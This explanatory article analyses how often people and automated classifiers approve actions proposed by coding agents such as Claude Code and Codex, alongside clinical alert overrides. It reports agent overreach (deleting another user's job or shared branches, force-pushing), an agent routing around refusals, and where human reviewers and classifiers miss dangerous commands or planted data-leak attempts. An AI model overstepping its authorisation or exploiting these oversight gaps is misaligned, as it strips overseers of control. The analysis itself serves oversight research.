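# How often people reject what AI systems propose, and how much their approval decides

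## What a review step is and what its rates count

Many AI systems propose an action and wait for a person to allow or refuse it. A coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, asks before it runs a command on a programmer's machine. Hospital prescribing software suggests a drug, and a moderation system holds a post until a moderator has looked at it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) point out in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for human oversight in high-risk settings. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in real use and found that 15 stop at some point to ask the user's permission.

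Users of Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The rate could be this high because nearly everything the agent proposes is fine, or because hardly anyone reads the prompts. It also depends a good deal on what was counted.

A *review step* is a point where a system's proposed action waits for a person, or another program, to allow or refuse it. The *approval rate* is the share of reviewed proposals the reviewer allows, and the *rejection rate* is the share the reviewer refuses. The two rates add up to 100% only if every proposal gets an answer, and often some don't.

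### The path of one proposal

Claude Code's documentation is detailed enough to follow one proposal from start to finish. Suppose the agent has edited some code and proposes running the project's tests with `npm test`.

Anthropic's program filters commands before any review. The developer can write rules that deny, ask about or allow particular commands. The program checks the rules in that order and applies the first match. It runs a built-in set of read-only commands, such as those that list files or search text, without asking anyone. `npm test` is not in that set, so if no rule covers it and the developer works in the mode where a person reviews commands, the program stops and shows a prompt.

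The prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command and four possible answers. Three of them approve the command: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; and yes, and hand the reviewing to an automatic classifier from now on. The fourth is no. Many reviewers get less information than this. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus, by default, ask for permission without giving any context.

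The answers also differ in how much effort they take. After a yes, the command runs and the agent goes on. A plain no ends the agent's turn, and the developer has to work out what to tell it next. The developer can refuse and still keep the agent working, but must open a comment field and type a reason. Yes is therefore the *default response*, meaning the answer that lets the reviewer carry on with the least effort.

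In the last step, the program logs "accept" or "reject" with a tag for where the decision came from. Anthropic lists six tags, and two of them, "config" and "hook", cover decisions that a setting or a script made without anyone answering a prompt.

In this example one yes covers one command, but other systems ask for more at a time. The coding agent Devin, as described in Wang and colleagues' survey, shows the user a whole plan and later a pull request, a bundle of code changes that someone must accept before it joins the project. The *unit of review* is what a single yes or no covers, and little can be inferred about a person's habits at one unit from their habits at another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved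 at least one type of agent action without looking closely. These are self-reports from a volunteer sample, so the 61% is rough. But the same people answered both questions, so the gap can't come from comparing careful developers with careless ones.

### Approving a proposal and overriding an alert

With hospital software, the roles are often reversed, so a person makes the proposal and the software checks it. For example, a doctor orders a drug, and the software applies a set of rules and warns that the dose is too high for the patient's kidneys. If the doctor keeps the order anyway, that is an *override*, which means setting aside a machine's alert or recommendation. For a busy person, an override has the same effect as an approval, because both let the work continue.

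The effort needed to override an alert depends on its design. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* distinguishes between passive alerts, which prescribers can ignore, soft stops, which they can close without making a decision, and hard stops, which require a response before they can continue. If a prescriber does nothing in response to a passive alert, the log will still show an override.

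A high override rate doesn't prove independent judgement. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) had a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse review 382 passive medication alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. The doctors had overridden 355 of them, or 92.9%. The panel judged only 28 of the alerts relevant to the patient, and the doctors had overridden 15 of those. It judged 353 of the doctors' responses appropriate. A doctor who overrode every alert unread would have scored about the same, because by the same standard they would have been right about all 354 irrelevant ones. The difference of one case means nothing, since the panel members agreed with one another only moderately about the alerts and less than that about the responses.

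Results also vary widely across hospitals. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that assessors judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

Some clinical alerts do make proposals, which makes the word "override" even more ambiguous. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure that arrived with orders for a drug and a blood test already ticked. Overriding that alert meant turning a proposal down, much like answering no in Claude Code, and doctors did it in 59.6% of 1,243 cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for one of the powers an overseer needs, along with stopping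 a system and modifying what it does. The meaning of an override rate therefore depends on whether the person or the system acted first.

Technical terms also change meaning between papers. Researchers often analyze oversight using signal detection theory, which describes how well an observer tells a signal from background noise, and they count "hits" and "false alarms". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) counts a hit when someone rejects an error and a false alarm when they reject a correct answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts a hit when someone accepts correct advice and a false alarm when they accept wrong advice. Somebody who accepts everything therefore has a hit rate of zero in the first paper and 100% in the second.

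### Two reviewers who both approve 97%

The *base rate* is the share of reviewed proposals that should be refused. The *catch rate* is the share of those bad proposals that the reviewer refuses. The *false-rejection rate* is the share of acceptable proposals that the reviewer refuses. The last two rates have different denominators, and neither denominator is the total number of proposals.

An invented example shows why that matters. Take 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are bad, so that the base rate is 1%. Two reviewers each approve 970 and refuse 30. One of them reads carefully and is a little overcautious:

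| Careful reviewer | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Good proposals | 20 | 970 | 990 |
| All | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The other reads nothing and refuses 30 proposals at random. On average that gives:

| Random reviewer | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals | 0.3 | 9.7 | 10 |
| Good proposals | 29.7 | 960.3 | 990 |
| All | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

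Both reviewers have an approval rate of 97%. The careful reviewer has a catch rate of 100% and a false-rejection rate of about 2%. The random reviewer's catch rate and false-rejection rate are both 3%, and this reviewer has about a three-in-four chance of catching none of the ten bad proposals.

The algebra is short. Write *b* for the base rate, *C* for the catch rate and *F* for the false-rejection rate. Then

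rejection rate = *b* × *C* + (1 − *b*) × *F*.

With *b* at 1%, the first term can add at most one percentage point to the rejection rate, however good the reviewer is. A rejection rate of 3% could come from a reviewer who catches every bad proposal and wrongly refuses 2.02% of the good ones, or from one who catches no bad proposals and wrongly refuses 3.03% of the good ones. Nobody would notice a difference of about one percentage point in false rejections, even though it is all that separates the best possible reviewer from a useless one at the same rejection rate.

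Rejecting more proposals does not by itself make a reviewer better at telling bad ones from good ones. If the random reviewer rejects 300 proposals instead of 30, the rejection rate rises to 30%, but on average only 3 of the rejected proposals are bad and 297 are good. *Beyond Accuracy* distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a reviewer separates bad proposals from good ones, from criterion, which is how much evidence of a problem the reviewer requires before rejecting. Rejecting more often changes the random reviewer's criterion but leaves their sensitivity at zero.

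The approval rate tells us something about the catch rate only when bad proposals are common. If 300 of the 1,000 proposals were bad, a reviewer who refused only 30 would have a catch rate of at most 10%. Calculating this limit requires the base rate, the share of proposals that are bad, which nobody knows in ordinary use. Some researchers therefore insert planted errors, proposals they know to be bad, and count how many the reviewer refuses.

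### What goes into the denominator

Somebody has to decide what counts as a reviewed proposal and what counts as a yes, and those decisions change the rate even when the reviewer's behaviour stays the same. Each row below starts from the original 970 approvals in 1,000 proposals, not from the result of the row above.

| Change | Approvals / total | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 970 / 1,000 | 97.0% |
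| Another 4,000 actions ran without a prompt and count as approvals | 4,970 / 5,000 | 99.4% |
| 300 of the approvals were for one identical command, and the reviewer chose "don't ask again" the first time | 671 / 701 | 95.7% |
| The reviewer closed 50 further prompts without answering, and they count as refusals | 970 / 1,050 | 92.4% |
| The reviewer edited 100 of the proposals before approving them, and these no longer count as approvals | 870 / 1,000 | 87.0% |
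| Each of the 30 refused proposals comes back twice, and the reviewer refuses it again | 970 / 1,060 | 91.5% |

In coding agents, the largest of these effects comes from actions that nobody sees. Claude Code's log marks a read-only command as an "accept" with the tag "config", so an analyst who counts every "accept" will attribute to the user thousands of decisions they never made. Even without those entries, rates aren't comparable between products, because filters differ in how many actions they approve without a prompt. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of an 84% cut in prompts from sandboxing, which confines commands to a sealed-off area and approves them automatically there. In the invented example, that cut would leave 160 prompts. If all 30 refusals were among them, the approval rate would drop to 81%, even though the reviewer refused the same actions as before.

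A *standing permission* is a rule or setting that approves future actions of a certain kind without asking again. When a developer picks "don't ask again" in an ordinary Claude Code session, the log records one decision by the user and labels every later match "config". In sessions that other software runs through Anthropic's developer kit, the log records each later match as a new approval by the user, so one click can count as several hundred approvals.

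Datasets differ in how they count unanswered requests. When a user dismisses a prompt, Claude Code logs a rejection. The problem is larger for pull requests, many of which become inactive. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear reviewer feedback on 67.9% of the rejected pull requests it sampled, and Devin automatically withdraws its own inactive ones, so some "rejections" involve no reviewer. Other datasets have a category between approval and rejection. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people who repeatedly reviewed code from agents, approvals made up 36.8% of the later reviews and requests for changes 5.6%. More than half of the reviews were neither, so subtracting the approval rate from 100% would greatly overstate rejections.

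An edited proposal can count as either an approval or a rejection. Some systems let the reviewer change a proposal before approving it, and Claude Code's log can record an "accept" even when the permission decision changed the content of the call. In Samal and colleagues' alert, a doctor who agreed with the drug but wanted another dose had to choose "will order different dose", which counted as an override. Only 11 of the 1,243 cases went this way, so counting them as overrides made little difference there.

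The number of steps left after a doctor accepted the alert mattered much more in that study. Accepting it moved the suggested orders into a basket, where doctors still had to sign them. Doctors placed the blood test in the basket in 28.2% of cases and signed 32.5% of those tests, or about 9% of all cases. Any of these three figures could reasonably be called the acceptance rate.

Repeats are the hardest to handle, because a second request may be a nuisance or a new question. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* treated alerts that recurred within the same year as potentially uninformative, while acknowledging that relevance always depends on the clinical situation. Doctors can also heed an alert at first and then reverse that decision by repeating the order. In an earlier study at the Seoul hospital, Park's group used only the log, counted an override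 whenever the doctor left the order unchanged, and found a rate of 61.9%. They then noticed that many doctors dropped an order after an alert and entered it again later, so for the 92.9% figure they also counted the same prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. Part of the increase has other causes, since the second study picked alerts that doctors often overrode and the hospital had meanwhile changed its drug database. Comparing the two counting methods within the second sample avoids these differences. The log showed 200 overrides and 182 heeded alerts in that sample. The review found 355 overrides, so at least 155 of the 182 apparently heeded alerts had ended with the doctor prescribing the drug anyway.

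## Permission prompts in coding agents

### When the agent has to ask

In Claude Code's Manual mode, a person reviews the program's proposed actions. According to Anthropic, the program stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. Read-only commands are exempt, but adding a single word can remove the exemption. For example, `find` searches for files and normally runs without approval, but adding `-delete` makes it delete the files it finds, so the program asks first. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program also asks about any command that it can't fully parse or that is longer than 10,000 characters, so some prompts appear because the program couldn't tell whether an action was risky.

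Other coding agents ask permission for different actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares the default settings of six of them. The table covers the agents' built-in file tools. Shell commands go through separate filters.

| Agent | Editing a file in the project | Using a file outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | asks | asks |
| Codex CLI | allows | asks before reading, refuses writing |
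| OpenCode | allows | asks |
| Gemini CLI | asks | refuses |
| Cursor | allows | allows |
| VS Code Copilot | asks | refuses |

By default, Cursor's file tools give the user no chance to refuse an edit. Gemini CLI prompts the user to approve or reject every edit inside the project and blocks any edit outside it without asking.

A single task can also set off dozens of prompts. Wang and colleagues give the example of asking Claude Code to reorganise the code that handles logins.

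### What the developer sees

The Claude Code prompt for `npm test` is about as easy to read as these prompts get. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a much harder one from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The developer had asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The prompt showed a one-line script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error and quit if it didn't, replaced the word with the command `sed -i`, and then searched the file for both the old word and the new one. The developer had to read the whole script to find out that it changed only that word. The developer could also approve the script and choose not to be asked about `sed -i` again, though that command can rewrite other files too.

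Claude Code lets developers attach a comment when they approve or reject an action. According to Anthropic, the program passes on a comment attached to an approval only after running the action. A developer who types "yes, but only on the test database" has therefore approved the command exactly as written. Anyone who wants a modified version has to reject the original, so some rejections are corrections to harmless commands.

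### The 93% and 97% figures

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's August 7 announcement put the approval rate at 97%. If the two figures are comparable, the rejection rate fell from 7% to 3% in less than five months.

Anthropic did not explain why the rejection rate fell. The agent may have got better at proposing acceptable commands, developers may have stopped reading the prompts, or Anthropic may have counted differently the second time. Standing permissions would, if anything, raise the rate, because they usually remove repeated approvals from the count.

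Neither article gives the number of prompts or users behind its figure, or breaks the figure down by type of command or by user. Either breakdown could change how the 97% should be interpreted. For example, if deletions made up 6% of prompts, and developers approved 60% of those and 99.5% of everything else, the overall rate would still be about 97%, but the developers would plainly be paying attention to the prompts that matter most.

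The breakdown by user matters because people who answer the most prompts dominate a pooled rate. If nine developers each answer 20 prompts and refuse 4, and a tenth answers 2,000 and refuses 30, the ten together refuse 66 of 2,180 prompts, or about 3%, even though nine of them refuse one in five. Claude Code's real users probably aren't this lopsided, but the published figure can't rule it out.

Anthropic thinks the 97% approval rate is a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It points out that users can say no, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This comparison is suggestive at best, because plans and commands differ in more than how carefully people read them.

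Both figures also predate a large change in the product. In mid-August Anthropic began starting new sessions in auto mode, where a classifier model, instead of the user, judges whether actions are acceptable. It has since extended this to terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Developers who still answer routine prompts have often chosen to, so their approval rate today might be different.

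### A dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

Anthropic paid for an experiment to find out what reviewers miss. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what it presented as a coding study, run in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

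Anthropic then tested auto mode on the same commands and published the totals and the number of disagreements in each direction. Subtraction gives the remaining cells.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers' catch rate was 13.6% and auto mode's was 89%. With a sample this large, chance could move the testers' figure by about two percentage points either way, too little to affect the comparison.

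The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. They refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5% of those it let through. If either the testers or auto mode could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, six more than auto mode alone.

Anthropic reported no false-rejection rate from the experiment for either the testers or auto mode, so random refusals could have produced the testers' 13.6%. If the testers refused ordinary prompts about 3% of the time, as Claude Code's users do, then they refused the dangerous command between four and five times as often, and at least some of them were reading the prompts. The rate matters for auto mode too, because a useless classifier that blocked every action would score 100% on this test.

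### How far the result reaches

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command wiped the disk. They also knew less about the project than its owner would, which makes an out-of-place command harder to notice. A developer working on their own project may well do better than 13.6%.

Knowing about the evaluation could instead have made the testers more careful, since people tend to take more care when watched. But they thought the study was about coding, so the extra care may have gone into the code. They may also have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could hurt anyone. It's hard to say which of these effects is largest. The experiment is good evidence that people can miss a plainly dangerous command most of the time, but its results can't reliably predict how often any particular team would miss one.

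Each tester saw only one planted command, so it is unclear whether one tester in seven reads every prompt and the rest read none, or every tester reads about one prompt in seven. A company could solve much of the problem by choosing its reviewers well only if the first is true. Giving each tester several planted commands would have shown which is the case.

Anthropic also had an interest in how the comparison came out, because it published these results in the article that announced auto mode as the new default. The article doesn't list the dangerous commands. If they resembled the kinds of action Anthropic had built auto mode to block, auto mode had an advantage that the testers lacked. This concern applies much more to the 89% than to the 13.6%, because approving a clearly dangerous command is a mistake no matter who chose the command.

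The headline comparison is with the typical reviewer, and a careful one might do better than both figures. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* called the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who already reviewed every action carefully. The August article still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers use) themselves.

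Some evidence also comes from real projects. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that did serious unrequested damage, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, versus 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing work of different riskiness, and flagged sessions are unusual. Still, damaging actions evidently get through in sessions where real developers do the approving.

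People can do far better than 13.6% under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. In one version, 34 participants approved or refused each of 18 actions, using prompts written in plain language. They blocked 59.6% of the seven actions that went beyond what the user had asked for and refused about 6% of the actions the task required, which works out to an overall approval rate of 73%. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

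It is unclear whether the plain descriptions caused the difference, because too much else differed as well. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, so participants saw questionable ones often, and they had only 18 prompts to review. Some of the overreach was also mild. For example, 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome.

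### Does attention fall during a session?

Anthropic also found that testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people and don't directly show that people tire over a session.

The testers who reached the fiftieth prompt may have been different from the start. Someone who approves everything unread gets through prompts quickly and is more likely to get that far. Suppose 80% of testers are careful and catch 20% of dangerous commands throughout the session, while the other 20% click quickly and catch 5% throughout. The average catch rate is 17% early in the session and 5% later if only the quick clickers get past 50 prompts. This would produce the full published fall without anyone becoming less attentive.

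Placing the command at random would remove only part of this problem, because only testers who get past the fiftieth prompt can see the command after it. A cleaner test would include only those testers and compare the ones who saw the command early with the ones who saw it late. Anthropic didn't publish such a comparison or say how many testers were in the early and late groups.

Auto mode's block rate stayed flat however long the session had run, so the drop from 17% to 5% probably didn't happen because later commands were harder to recognise. Some decline within individuals is likely, since reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* wrote 28% fewer comments as their approvals rose. My best guess is that the drop has a mixture of causes, and that the true effect of a long session is somewhat smaller.

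### What developers report

Surveys reach developers who work on their own projects, but they rely on self-reports. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

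The 61% among careful code reviewers compares with 67% among the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. However, developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line listings of what changed in the code, less often approved four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands, without reviewing them closely.

Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported no such knowledge. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and click through more prompts. They suggest that some developers now pay attention to the agent's output instead of the prompts, and 57% of respondents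 said they watch the output so that they can step in. A single survey can't show whether that is the reason, or whether people became lax before they learned about the incidents.

These percentages also don't measure mistakes, because approving a familiar test command without studying it is sensible. The survey had no question about lists of pre-approved commands, so two developers who gave the same answer may have been seeing very different prompts.

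In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that stopping to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent.

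In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's experiment, in which hired testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. Practitioners may overestimate how careful they are, or hired testers may be less careful than people who have to live with the consequences. Neither study can show which explanation is right, because the survey recorded no actual decisions and the experiment involved no one's real work.

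### What the prompt leaves out

In Anthropic's experiment, testers could spot the danger by reading the text, but reading often isn't enough. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code that file contains. An ordinary command to build a project can run a hidden script that reads the user's login keys. The 31 reports can't be used to estimate how common this is, since people mostly report things that went wrong, but they do mean that even a reviewer who reads every word will miss some dangerous actions.

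The practitioners also wanted to know whether an action could be undone. They said that deleting a file that has a backup is a very different decision from making an irreversible change to the system. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether and how the user can roll an action back. Otherwise, a developer has to work out the worst case from the command alone, usually in the middle of doing something else.

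Many bad proposals are valid commands that don't match the user's request. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to somebody else. A developer who saw only the deletion command would have had to remember the name of their own job to spot the problem. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 67.3% of respondents said they were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task, but they have to check the fit themselves.

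The scope of a refusal can be just as unclear. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees was using Codex to track down a bug and turned down several of its requests. After a while Codex stopped asking and continued the work another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether this respected the earlier refusals. Agents often look for an alternative after a refusal, which is frequently what the user wants. But a developer who refuses to let an agent open a password file may want it to avoid only that file, or anything that needs the password, and the prompt records the same "no" in either case.

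## Standing permissions and automated reviewers in coding agents

Developers can turn off permission prompts, and by mid-2026 most Claude Code users had done so for at least some commands. Depending on the method, a rule the developer wrote earlier or a second model then determines whether a command runs, or the command runs without review.

### How a prompt disappears

An allow-rule can cover more than the person who wrote it intended. For example, a rule in a sample settings file from Anthropic lets the agent run any of the project's npm scripts without asking, including scripts added later. Teams can store the file with the project, and Anthropic explains that everyone who copies the repository then gets the same permissions. A new team member can therefore start with permissions they never chose.

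Answering "yes, and don't ask again" has much the same effect, but the developer decides in the middle of a task and usually has one command in mind. Wang and colleagues point out that these clicks only widen what an agent may do. They found no product with a principled way to narrow the permissions again.

Bypass mode is the most permissive. In Claude Code, it lets almost every action run immediately, except those that match a deny or ask rule and a few others, such as deleting the user's home directory. Anthropic recommends it only on isolated machines where the agent can't damage anything that matters. Codex has a similar setting called Full Access.

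Codex uses a sandbox to avoid many approval prompts. By default, it can read files, edit inside a chosen folder and run commands there with no network access, all without asking the user to approve individual actions.

A program can also eliminate prompts by refusing actions automatically. Claude Code has a "don't ask" mode, meant for automated pipelines, that refuses every action that would otherwise require a person's approval at a prompt. A log from such a pipeline could show a high rejection rate even though no person reviewed any of the actions.

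The newest replacement for human approval is an *automated reviewer*, a model that approves or refuses another model's proposed actions. Anthropic released its version, auto mode, on 24 March 2026 (Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex about a month later. Wang and colleagues still wrote in their survey of the field as of April that no deployed system relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe.

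### How common standing permissions are

Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands by hand, and that this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. It also found that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

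Anthropic doesn't say how much the 49.5% and the 62% overlap, so the share of users with some kind of standing permission could be anywhere from 62% to 100%. The 62% would also include someone who clicked "don't ask again" once, months ago, so having used an option doesn't mean that a user relies on it.

How much the rules cover matters more than how many people have one. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules for programs such as Python, which will run any code the agent gives them. It regards the two kinds of rule as equivalent in practice. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule has in effect switched off prompts for the shell. If they cover only those who wrote a rule, about half of that group has, or 24% of active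 users. Either way, many developers who were nominally approving commands saw prompts for only some of them.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with the word "python". One settings file always allowed the command that starts another instance of Codex with its checks switched off.

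### How auto mode reviews an action

In one case that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated lines of work on a project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked the ones that matched a pattern and tried to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

In the March 2026 design, an action passes through up to three tiers. The first immediately allows read-only actions and anything covered by an allow-rule, as in Manual mode. The second approves edits inside the project folder, because the developer can inspect and reverse them later. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder. The branch deletion is a shell command, so it reaches the classifier unless an allow-rule covers it.

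Broad allow-rules would defeat this arrangement, so the program suspends them while the user is in auto mode. For example, it suspends a rule for all Python commands but keeps a rule for `npm test`.

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the action passes, it runs. If the first stage flags the action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.

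The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the output of its tools so that the agent's excuses, or text planted in a file, can't sway the verdict. When Anthropic put the explanations and tool output back as a test, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions, where the agent does more than the user authorised. But without them, if the agent proposes cancelling job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. Anthropic also tried removing the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

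Under the classifier's instructions, a vague request to clean up doesn't authorise a mass deletion, so the classifier blocks the command to delete the branches. The agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

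| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts the number of blocked ordinary actions from 850 to 40, but it lets through about five more of the 52 overeager actions. The complete system wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions and catches 83% of real overeager ones.

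With only 52 cases, sampling error alone means the true miss rate could be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. The measured rate is probably also too low, because every case came from a session where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, which excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the same 52 cases to tune the first stage and to choose what the classifier receives, and a system usually does somewhat better on the cases used to tune it.

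In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but treated something the user had said as permission for it. When one user said "clean up the PR", the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history.

Better detection of dangerous commands wouldn't fix this, because the difficulty is knowing what the user meant. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that people have to stay involved because no model, however capable, can supply information that is missing from the user's instructions. The user does have this information, but also has to apply it when the prompt appears. Even when commands were plainly dangerous, Anthropic's testers let most of them through.

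Even with a low false-rejection rate, most blocks can be mistakes when bad actions are rare. If 100 of 100,000 actions were bad, the March classifier would block 83 of them and about 400 good actions, so roughly five blocks in six would be mistakes. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, which Anthropic offers as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but at a false-rejection rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block.

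### Changes since March

Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model and given it more information. When a command could discard unsaved work, the program now checks whether any exists and gives the classifier the result. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public or private. In many sessions the review now runs on Anthropic's servers, and if the server returns no verdict, the program blocks the action.

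The rules on consent have become stricter. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a user who wants to clear a block has to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" is no longer enough without naming the branch. This change is aimed at the main cause of the March misses, but the August article gives no new miss rate for overeager actions. Some attempts to send data outside the company now stay blocked even if the user approves them, unless the user leaves auto mode or runs the command personally.

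Other changes loosened the system. In March the default rules blocked direct uploads to a project's main branch, but they now allow them. Repeated blocks also no longer end an unattended session. The agent keeps working without running the blocked action.

A few prompts remain even in auto mode. If the agent tries to delete something like the user's home directory in a terminal session, the user gets a prompt with a two-minute countdown. An ordinary prompt stalls the work until someone answers, but if nobody answers this one in time, the program refuses the command and the agent can get on with something else, so a careless user does less damage.

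Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks before and after one round of improvements. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The attacks are deliberately more malicious than anything Claude does unprompted, so the 7% miss rate doesn't replace the 17% from March.

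### How OpenAI's Auto-review works

The Codex agent works freely inside a sandbox but has to request permission for anything beyond it, such as reaching a blocked website or editing a file outside the allowed folders. In the ordinary mode, the request goes to the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that in auto-review mode, the request goes to a second Codex agent, whose only job is to decide whether the action should run.

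The reviewing agent gets a condensed transcript and the exact request. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it sees the main agent's visible messages and tool outputs, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also make read-only checks, such as reading a file, but it rarely does. In the case of the job called "abc123", it could at least find out where the name came from.

If the reviewer approves, the action runs. If it refuses, the main agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user. Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

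The user can approve an action the reviewer has refused, but the approval covers only that exact action and one further attempt. The request then goes back to the reviewer, which takes the approval into account. It can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users permit that kind of action.

### Two approval rates for one system

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate OpenAI's internal use of Codex with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

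| What the rate counts | Calculation | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that reached the reviewer | 713 / 720 | 99.0% |
| All actions | 9,993 / 10,000 | 99.93% |

OpenAI's published approval rate for reviewed actions is 99.1%, slightly above the 99.0% in the table, because it comes from a separate sample of real traffic. The 99.93% figure is for the same reviewer but also counts the sandboxed actions. There are so many of these that the overall approval rate would be 92.8% even if the reviewer refused every request.

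In this example, Auto-review interrupts the user 3 times instead of the 720 times manual mode would have, a 240-fold reduction. OpenAI puts the usual reduction at roughly 200-fold.

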